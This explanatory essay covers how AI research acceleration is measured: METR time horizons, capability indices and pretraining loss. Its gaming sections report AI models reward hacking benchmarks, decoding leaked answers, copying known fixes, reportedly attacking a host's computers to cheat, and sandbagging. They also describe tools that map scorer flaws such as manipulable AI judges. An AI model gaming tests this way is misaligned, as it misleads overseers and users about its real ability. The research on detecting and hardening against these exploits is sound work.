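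Critics have challenged almost every step of this calculation. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing large conclusions about AI timelines and individual models from just 14 tasks. It also objects to the shape of the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

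The logistic fit also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption using results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters for measuring acceleration, because a burst of progress on the chart may only mean that models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range.

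The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and leaves out those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon and does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it, and could occur if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

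METR's own revisions support a similar conclusion about the size of the errors, but they give less reassurance about the trend. When METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, it reported that its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This was within the old margin of error, but METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

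METR concedes many of the limits that critics point out. It says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also says its human times best describe a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor. When METR compared contractors with the maintainers of its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. An eight-hour horizon could therefore correspond to an hour or two of work by someone who knows the code well. METR defends the exponential trend by arguing that it fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve.

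### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when models succeed at so many of its tasks that it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. The time horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, which is hard to estimate when the agent rarely fails. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

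Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only five, and it estimated the rest. Getting two successful human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work, more than all the human attempts at the original suite took. At $150 an hour, the rate in METR's first developer trial, that would cost $480,000 if every attempt succeeded. In the largest part of the original suite, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. At that success rate, the cost would be over $900,000, not including task design.

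Time is as much of a problem as money, because testers have to wait at least a month to measure a month-long task, and models improve in the meantime. Very long tasks are also hard to keep self-contained, since a person on a month-long project would normally ask colleagues questions, change the plan and perhaps discover that the original goal was wrong. If testers remove all of that, the task may resemble little real research.

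### METR's November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, using some tasks far longer than those in the old suite and others more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons on these largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old doubling time of seven months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on the new tasks with checkable answers.

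Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If they were wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered for the old suite, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The best models are clearly far ahead of those of early 2025, but the 27-hour figure is too uncertain to use as a precise limit in a safety policy. Horizons can also depend on how testers treat cheating, as METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

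The tasks that need judgement may be the more informative part of the update. In one, METR had models design new AI evaluations for its own research. METR staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models had improved, as METR rated the best designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". In another task, models did worse than people at rating the quality of philosophical arguments.

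These results are limited because METR has only a few such tasks, and other experts might dispute its staff's opinion of what makes a good evaluation. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

### What success on checkable tasks implies

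Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A research-task benchmark has good construct validity as a test of how fast an agent can improve a training script, but much less as a test of whether AI can do AI research.

Other parts of research, besides choosing experiments, also lack a quick, checkable answer. Only an expensive training run can show for certain whether a method that helps small models also helps large ones. Researchers also have to notice when a good result comes from a flawed measurement, and decide when to abandon a project that might still succeed. A benchmark can include small versions of these decisions, as RE-Bench does with its task on predicting the settings for a larger run, but only where its makers already know the answer or can afford to compute it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says people at the company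 still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Success on checkable tasks is decent evidence of a person's wider research ability, but weaker evidence of an AI model's. A person who can complete a difficult 27-hour engineering project has usually spent years in the field and developed some judgement along the way. AI developers train models heavily through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a program can check the answer, so checkable tasks are easy to train on as well as easy to put in a benchmark. The research group Epoch AI found that AI capabilities have accelerated, but warns that its evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics and that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

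There are reasons to take the checkable results seriously. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones. METR's update found that newer models have also improved at designing evaluations. And an agent with poor judgement can sometimes compensate by testing a hundred ideas instead of picking the best three. This works well when a test takes ten minutes on one chip, but not when each test occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

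METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 combined philosophical arguments with results from a restricted version of a public contest, in which entrants train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). After similar testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D. A large jump in the score changed METR's view of the model's engineering ability much more than its view of whether the model could automate all of AI R&D.

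Results from real work support the same conclusion. OpenAI tested its agents on tasks from its own researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, they finished 46% of the tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Coding is supposed to be the part of research that is easy to check, so ease of checking cannot fully explain these results. Large, unfamiliar codebases may be just as much of an obstacle. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

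The investor and author Ramez Naam used such data to attack the whole time horizon trend. He calculated that on tasks from inside the companies, models have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He extrapolated using a capability index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. Another part probably comes from whose work was timed. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, so if the companies' figures describe their own experienced staff, the gap would shrink to somewhere between twofold and eightfold.

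Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to answer, because a constant difference between contractors and staff cannot explain it. He says the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A few months of data from one company is limited evidence, and the tasks researchers give agents tend to get harder as the agents improve. But if the slower growth persists, a developer estimating acceleration from METR's doubling time would overestimate it.

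A benchmark task can also test people and AI together, which brings some human judgement back into the measurement. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, much like the RE-Bench task, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Nobody had to work without AI, so METR avoided the refusals that undermined its larger developer trial, but the pilot cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Participants also did not choose what to work on, since METR had already decided that the script was worth speeding up.

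## Estimating acceleration from capability trends

Converting a labour uplift into an acceleration figure requires exponents and shares that nobody knows well. An analyst can avoid them by measuring the capabilities of models instead of the productivity of researchers. If a company's models now gain more ability each year than they used to, its progress has accelerated, whatever the cause. This method needs a scale that can score both a model from 2023 and one from 2026, and on which a point means about the same amount of progress everywhere. The analyst must then separately estimate how much of any speedup came from AI.

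### The model behind a capability index

A single benchmark cannot be that scale, because old models score close to zero on a hard test and new ones get nearly full marks on an easy one. A capability index avoids this by combining many benchmarks, and most of the evidence on acceleration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or a variant of it. The ECI relies on item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives this formula for a companion index made from mathematics questions, and the ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks:

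P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

*P* is the score that the formula predicts for a model on a benchmark, and θ is the model's ability. The benchmark's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model would score 50%. Its slope, *a*, describes how sharply scores rise as ability passes that point. A program fits the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to all the recorded results, so nobody has to decide in advance which benchmarks are hard. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch set those of the mathematics index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, to match the ECI.

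Suppose there are two benchmarks with difficulties of 130 and 150, and both have a slope of 0.2:

| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | over 99% | 88% |

The index rises by 10 points with each model. On the easier benchmark alone, progress would seem to almost stop after the second model, while on the harder one alone it would seem to speed up sharply at the same point. A new model can also be scored on the same scale without being tested on the easier benchmark.

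### From a change of slope to an acceleration

Suppose the score of a company's best model rose by 12 points a year for two years, reaching 150, and then rose to 168 in the third year. The yearly gain went from 12 points to 18, so the acceleration is 18 / 12, or 1.5x. In practice, analysts fit two straight lines that meet at a break and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

A one-time jump can produce the same result after a year. A company might make a single advance worth 6 points and then carry on at 12 points a year:

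| Months after the break | Jump of 6 points, then 12 a year | Steady 18 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 150 |
| 6 | 162 | 159 |
| 12 | 168 | 168 |
| 24 | 180 | 186 |

In the first case, the company returns to its old pace immediately after the jump. We cannot distinguish the two cases using a model at month 12, but we can using models at other dates, so the number and timing of the data points matter a lot.

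The ratio also depends on the baseline. If the 24 points in the two earlier years came as 15 in one year and 9 in the next, 18 points is an acceleration of 1.5x over the two-year average, 2x over the slower year, and 1.2x over the faster one.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR published the most detailed estimate of this kind on 5 November 2026. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal data to Epoch's public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

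METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. That judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

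The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It excludes uncertainty about which models to include and how task difficulty is spread. When METR varied its assumption about that spread, it got estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Benchmark results are good evidence of which tasks are harder, but much weaker evidence of how much harder they are. In the invented example, an assumption that shrank all distances above 150 by a quarter would reduce the gain from 18 points to 13.5 and the acceleration from 1.5x to 1.1x. Fithian's finding that difficulty for AI rises unevenly with task length suggests that such distortions are a real possibility.

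METR's estimate also fell to 1.4x when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9x figure is presumably too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the 1.4x figure misleading. An estimate that changes this much with the choice of comparison models can support a claim that progress sped up, but hardly a claim that it sped up by a particular multiple.

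### Why unreleased models changed the estimate

Anthropic shared scores for unreleased models with METR. METR dated each model from the day most of Anthropic's staff could use it, so that it could place a model that never went on sale on the same timeline as the others.

Before these scores appeared, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already far above the earlier trend, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* described the company as having made about half a year of normal progress in two months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the internal models rule out a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, though he concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one. He notes that the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

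They do not rule out a mixture of the two. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. The user also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Each pair may be versions of the same underlying model. If so, METR had fewer independent data points than appear on its chart.

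### Choosing the baseline period

Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and METR acknowledged that this could make the later increase look larger. A longer baseline would reduce the effect of the slow stretch, but it could also include a period when the whole field worked differently. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score in the industry began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused much of the speedup. An analyst who used 2022 and 2023 as the baseline would therefore find that the rate of progress had nearly doubled before AI was contributing much to research.

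A 2024 baseline, which OpenAI uses in its policy, has a related problem. If the industry's rate nearly doubled in April 2024, the average for that year combines the slower and faster rates. A company that has stayed at the faster rate since then would appear to have accelerated about 1.2x.

A later baseline has the opposite problem, because AI may already have been speeding up progress during that period. If AI had already sped up progress by 1.2x during METR's baseline period, a further 1.9x increase would be almost 2.3x compared with a world without AI assistance. Descriptions of the baseline also differ, even among people close to the work. Cotra writes that METR compared the latest year with the previous twelve months, but METR's baseline was 19 months long. If the data include a slow stretch, that difference could change the result, so acceleration figures should be reported with their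 baseline dates.

### How much of the speedup METR attributes to AI

Anthropic's models could improve faster for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. METR's published case for giving AI most of the credit is partly a process of elimination:

1. Anthropic's models are improving faster than they did in the baseline period.
2. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.
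3. Other causes besides AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but a smaller one by October 2026.
4. AI therefore accounts for most of the current increase, perhaps 80%.

METR is confident in ruling out training compute, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. METR had Anthropic's internal records, so it did not have to guess from public announcements. However, compute for experiments could still have grown faster.

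The remaining causes are harder to exclude. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup, and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR called its 80% figure a subjective guess with substantial uncertainty. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the continuing pace mostly to AI, so readers outside the company have to take the most important step in the argument largely on trust.

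The 80% is a share of the increase in the rate, not of the whole rate. If progress is at 2x and AI supplies 80% of the extra 1x, then without AI it would be at 1.2x. AI is therefore multiplying the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) also arrives at 1.7x. The same calculation would give 1.3x if AI supplied only half of the increase, or if it supplied 80% but the overall acceleration was 1.4x, METR's lower estimate.

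Lifland and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts of AI progress are among the most aggressive. Even their most bullish forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a 1.7x AI-driven acceleration by November at under 4%. They decided that their model had been wrong. It seems right to give METR's estimate more weight than the forecast, because METR had data from inside a company, while the forecast rested on guesses about how AI affects research. Someone with more faith in the model could still treat the mismatch as a reason to doubt METR's estimate.

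### The case for a slower reading

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation of the break in Anthropic's trend: the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning might just have reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. The industry's best ECI score began to rise twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company has had one doubling, at different times, so the industry's best models are not improving at four times the original rate, as they would be if the frontier had sped up twice. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, so they might not explain Anthropic's either.

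This objection is serious because METR also thinks that other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025. The main question is why Anthropic was still improving at the faster rate a year later. AI may not be the reason, because a new training method can apparently raise the slope for a long time instead of producing a jump that wears off. OpenAI's models continued to improve at their new rate after 2024, even though AI agents were initially of little use for research.

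Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) agrees that some of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. He still thinks that AI is already much better at research than he had realised. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress is faster but doubts that AI caused it should conclude that the same research effort now produces more progress.

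Public scores from the first months of 2026 also fit the slower reading. In Epoch AI's data, the best public model's score rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 150 in early August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and to 158.6 in early March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro. The rate was about 15 points a year in both periods, so the frontier was not speeding up, although an error of two points in any of these scores would change the rates considerably. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

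Other public measures don't all show even the earlier speedup. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted results it had not yet been fitted to. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, but on the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. It also warns that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

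None of this public evidence can rule out an acceleration inside Anthropic after March 2026, and METR had access to internal data that the sceptics lacked. Later data should help show which explanation is right. If reinforcement learning caused the doubling, Anthropic's new slope should stay roughly constant. If AI is now the main cause and each better model helps more with the next, the slope should keep rising, unless the growing difficulty of finding improvements cancels the extra help.

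### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, which involves no benchmark tasks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge quantity of text. To calculate its loss, testers give the model text that it did not train on and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

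loss = average of −ln(p)

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss, or log-perplexity, of zero. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. GPT-3.5 therefore typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, compared with about 45% for a model with a loss of 0.8.

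In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of loss for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that AI progress accelerated 7x, because equal falls in loss are not equal amounts of progress. Loss usually approaches a floor, and each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and the distance above it is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.1. Going from 0.91 to 0.86 then takes 3.7 times as much compute, but going from 0.81 to 0.76 takes 5.8 times as much. Pretraining progress could therefore have accelerated by more than 7x when measured by the compute that the old methods would have needed. This measure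 does not show how much the finished models improved.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published his company's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Reinforcement learning supplied much of the progress in 2024 and 2025, so OpenAI's models could improve quickly while their pretraining loss hardly moved. If pretraining had supplied a tenth of progress in that period and everything else continued as before, a sevenfold speedup in pretraining progress would make overall progress 1.6 times as fast (0.1 × 7 + 0.9). If pretraining had supplied a fifth, overall progress would be 2.2 times as fast.

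The slow baseline makes the ratio look especially dramatic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by about 0.08, which is as much as the slow line falls in three and a half years. This suggests that OpenAI made most of its early gains by 2023 and then made very little progress in pretraining until 2026. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved its technical problems, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and use computing power it already had. The user does not claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have presented it as the default explanation. It would account for a sudden fall in loss without any help from AI. If it is correct, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

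Neither the ECI nor MCI, another measure of capability, shows the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output, the text they write while working on a problem. A model with a worse pretraining loss might then match one with a better loss on benchmarks by using a longer chain of reasoning effectively. METR described the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

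## How results can be gamed, upward and downward

Gaming means changing a reported result, up or down, without a matching change in the underlying ability. Legitimate optimisation changes the ability too, as when training a model on thousands of varied programming problems raises its score and makes it better at programming. Honest errors aren't gaming either, because nobody chooses them for their effect on the score. One example is the statistical mistake that inflated METR's time horizons for recent models.

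Overfitting is harder to classify because it happens in ordinary training without anyone intending it. A model overfits when it learns details of its training data that don't carry over to new problems. Overfitting becomes gaming when a developer keeps adjusting a model to one test and then presents the score as evidence of general ability.

Some cases are hard to judge even with all the facts. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics chips, and a few submissions ran 10 to 12 times faster by calculating less precisely. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, considered these arguably legitimate and set their cutoff for cheating just above those speedups. Whether they were right depends on how much precision the program's users need. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then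 found and decoded the answers online, which takes considerable skill but not the kind the benchmark is meant to measure.

Developers, models and benchmark owners can each move a result in either direction:

| Who | Ways to raise a result | Ways to lower a result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training on test material, tuning to the task set, reporting only the best variant | Weak elicitation, small budgets, leaving out the strongest internal model |
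| Model | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
| Benchmark owner | Giving a favoured company extra attempts or data | Scoring rules that reject valid solutions |

### Reward hacking in research tasks

A model reward hacks when it raises its score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 did this in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that the most hackable task was making a fine-tuning script run faster. METR used a similar task in its 2026 pilot on how much AI speeds people up.

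METR also tried changing the instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Instruction to the model | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

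The rates are all multiples of 5%, so METR may have made as few as 20 attempts with each instruction. In that case a rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and most of the differences between instructions could be due to chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the AI systems knew the cheating went against users' intentions.

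The problem persists in newer models. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, collects several cases from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the task in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successes came from retrieving a known solution. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Studies differ on whether more capable models hack more often, though Rogero finds that their methods are more sophisticated.

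### What automated audits found

Benchmark makers usually repair a flaw only after a model has exploited it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool called BenchJack to find flaws beforehand. They first sorted known incidents into eight types:

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent shares an environment with the scoring program and can interfere with it |
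| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Running untrusted code | The scoring program executes material that the agent controls |
| Manipulable AI judge | Text in the answer sways the model that marks it |
| Weak matching | An answer passes because it contains expected words |
| Gaps in scoring logic | An easier result earns full marks |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scoring program believes a report that the agent could have altered |
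| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access to the machine or the internet than it needs |

BenchJack directs a coding agent to map how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search for the eight types of flaw, and then build an attack that gets the highest score it can without solving any of the tasks. The attack must go through the benchmark's official process and may use only information and actions available to a model being tested.

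Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws. Its attacks earned nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten. One of these was MLE-bench, the set of Kaggle competitions, where the main problems were exposed answers and gaps in the scoring logic. Most of the damage came from a few flaws that affected every task at once, above all poor isolation and reliance on untrusted output.

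Zhong and colleagues found much lower rates of hacking with a different method. They told three leading models to find shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, but showed them only the task and not the scoring program. The models hacked 323 tasks, or 16%. On the 89-task version of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, they hacked 13 tasks. BenchJack's attack, also run on 89 tasks, worked on more than 90% of them. BenchJack could study the benchmark's code before designing its attack, so its figure is closer to the worst case, while the 16% is closer to what a model would find by itself if it looked for shortcuts.

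A model may solve a hackable task honestly, so neither figure is the share of published scores that came from cheating. Cheating can still have a large effect on a real score. The model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from fixes it found in the projects' own history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%.

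### How well the repairs worked

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the benchmarks and then ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which had stricter scoring and kept the agent well away from the scoring program. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks in these four were hackable, and two of the four had no hackable tasks. Where the agent and the scoring program ran in the same place, small repairs were not enough, and the makers would have to redesign the benchmark.

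Repairs can also make a test too strict. Zhong and colleagues therefore used three AI agents in what they call a hacker-fixer loop. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the scoring program to block the attack, and a solver tries the task honestly. The loop keeps a change only if the solver still passes. The hacker can read the scoring program, which helps it find attacks that a stronger model might discover later. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

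The researchers then attacked the repaired benchmarks with stronger models than the one that had made the repairs:

| Test | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: attacks based on published exploits | 62% succeed | 0% |
| KernelBench: attacks with no hints | 76% succeed | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks based on published exploits | 50% succeed | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks with no hints | 39% succeed | 17% |
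| Terminal-Bench: honest attempts | 76% pass | 65% |

KernelBench was easier to protect because all its tasks share one scoring program. However, to save time, the researchers checked the KernelBench repairs against a single reference solution instead of a solver agent. The final scoring program blocked every attack but also rejected every honest solution in the evaluation. After the researchers had the fixer relax two defences, 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed and the attacks still failed.

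A drop in honest passes like the one on Terminal-Bench could distort trends. If a benchmark's owner tightened the scoring between two models and did not retest the older one, the newer model would look worse than it is and progress would seem slower.

Zhong and colleagues exclude what they call developer-assisted cheating, in which a developer gives its model the answers. No change to the scoring program can prevent this if the developer also runs the test.

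### Training and tuning for the test

A developer can raise a score without leaking any answers by training on material that closely resembles the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect using data from Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

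LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard, which has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, is not the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which constantly receives new questions from human voters. This is a fair defence of Chatbot Arena, but the same difference makes the result more relevant to AI research benchmarks, which usually also have fixed tasks and automatic scoring.

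The fewer tasks a benchmark has at the difficulty that matters most, the easier it is to tune a model to them. In 2025, the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for relying on them. A developer that trained heavily on similar problems could have lengthened its model's horizon without making the model much better at research. Makers of databases and compilers have long faced the same temptation, and they call an optimisation that is useful only on the test a "benchmark special".

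### Reporting the best of many variants

Developers usually finish with several versions of a model and have to choose one. If they test all of them and publish only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high even if every test was fair. Suppose that *N* variants are equally good, and that random noise shifts each score independently. The probability that the luckiest variant is no more than *x* standard deviations above the true level is:

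P(best ≤ x) = Φ(x)^N

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single variant's noise is no more than *x* standard deviations above zero. All *N* variants have to stay below *x*, so their probabilities multiply. The average of the best score rises quickly at first and then more slowly:

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
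| 10 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.2 |

If 27 variants all have a true score of 70 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, a developer who reports only the best result can expect to report about 76. If a single variant has a 5% chance of passing a given threshold, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the 27 will pass it.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped and that a gap of this size was ordinary noise. But a developer can benefit from that noise if it can publish the higher score and discard the lower one.

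The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place, and at about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena got about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. By the table above, a gain of 11 points implies noise with a standard deviation of about 5. The simulated gains would need a standard deviation of 65 or 27, far more than voting noise could produce. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the technical note behind LMArena's reply, explains most of the gap by pointing out that some of the simulated variants really are better. It also argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

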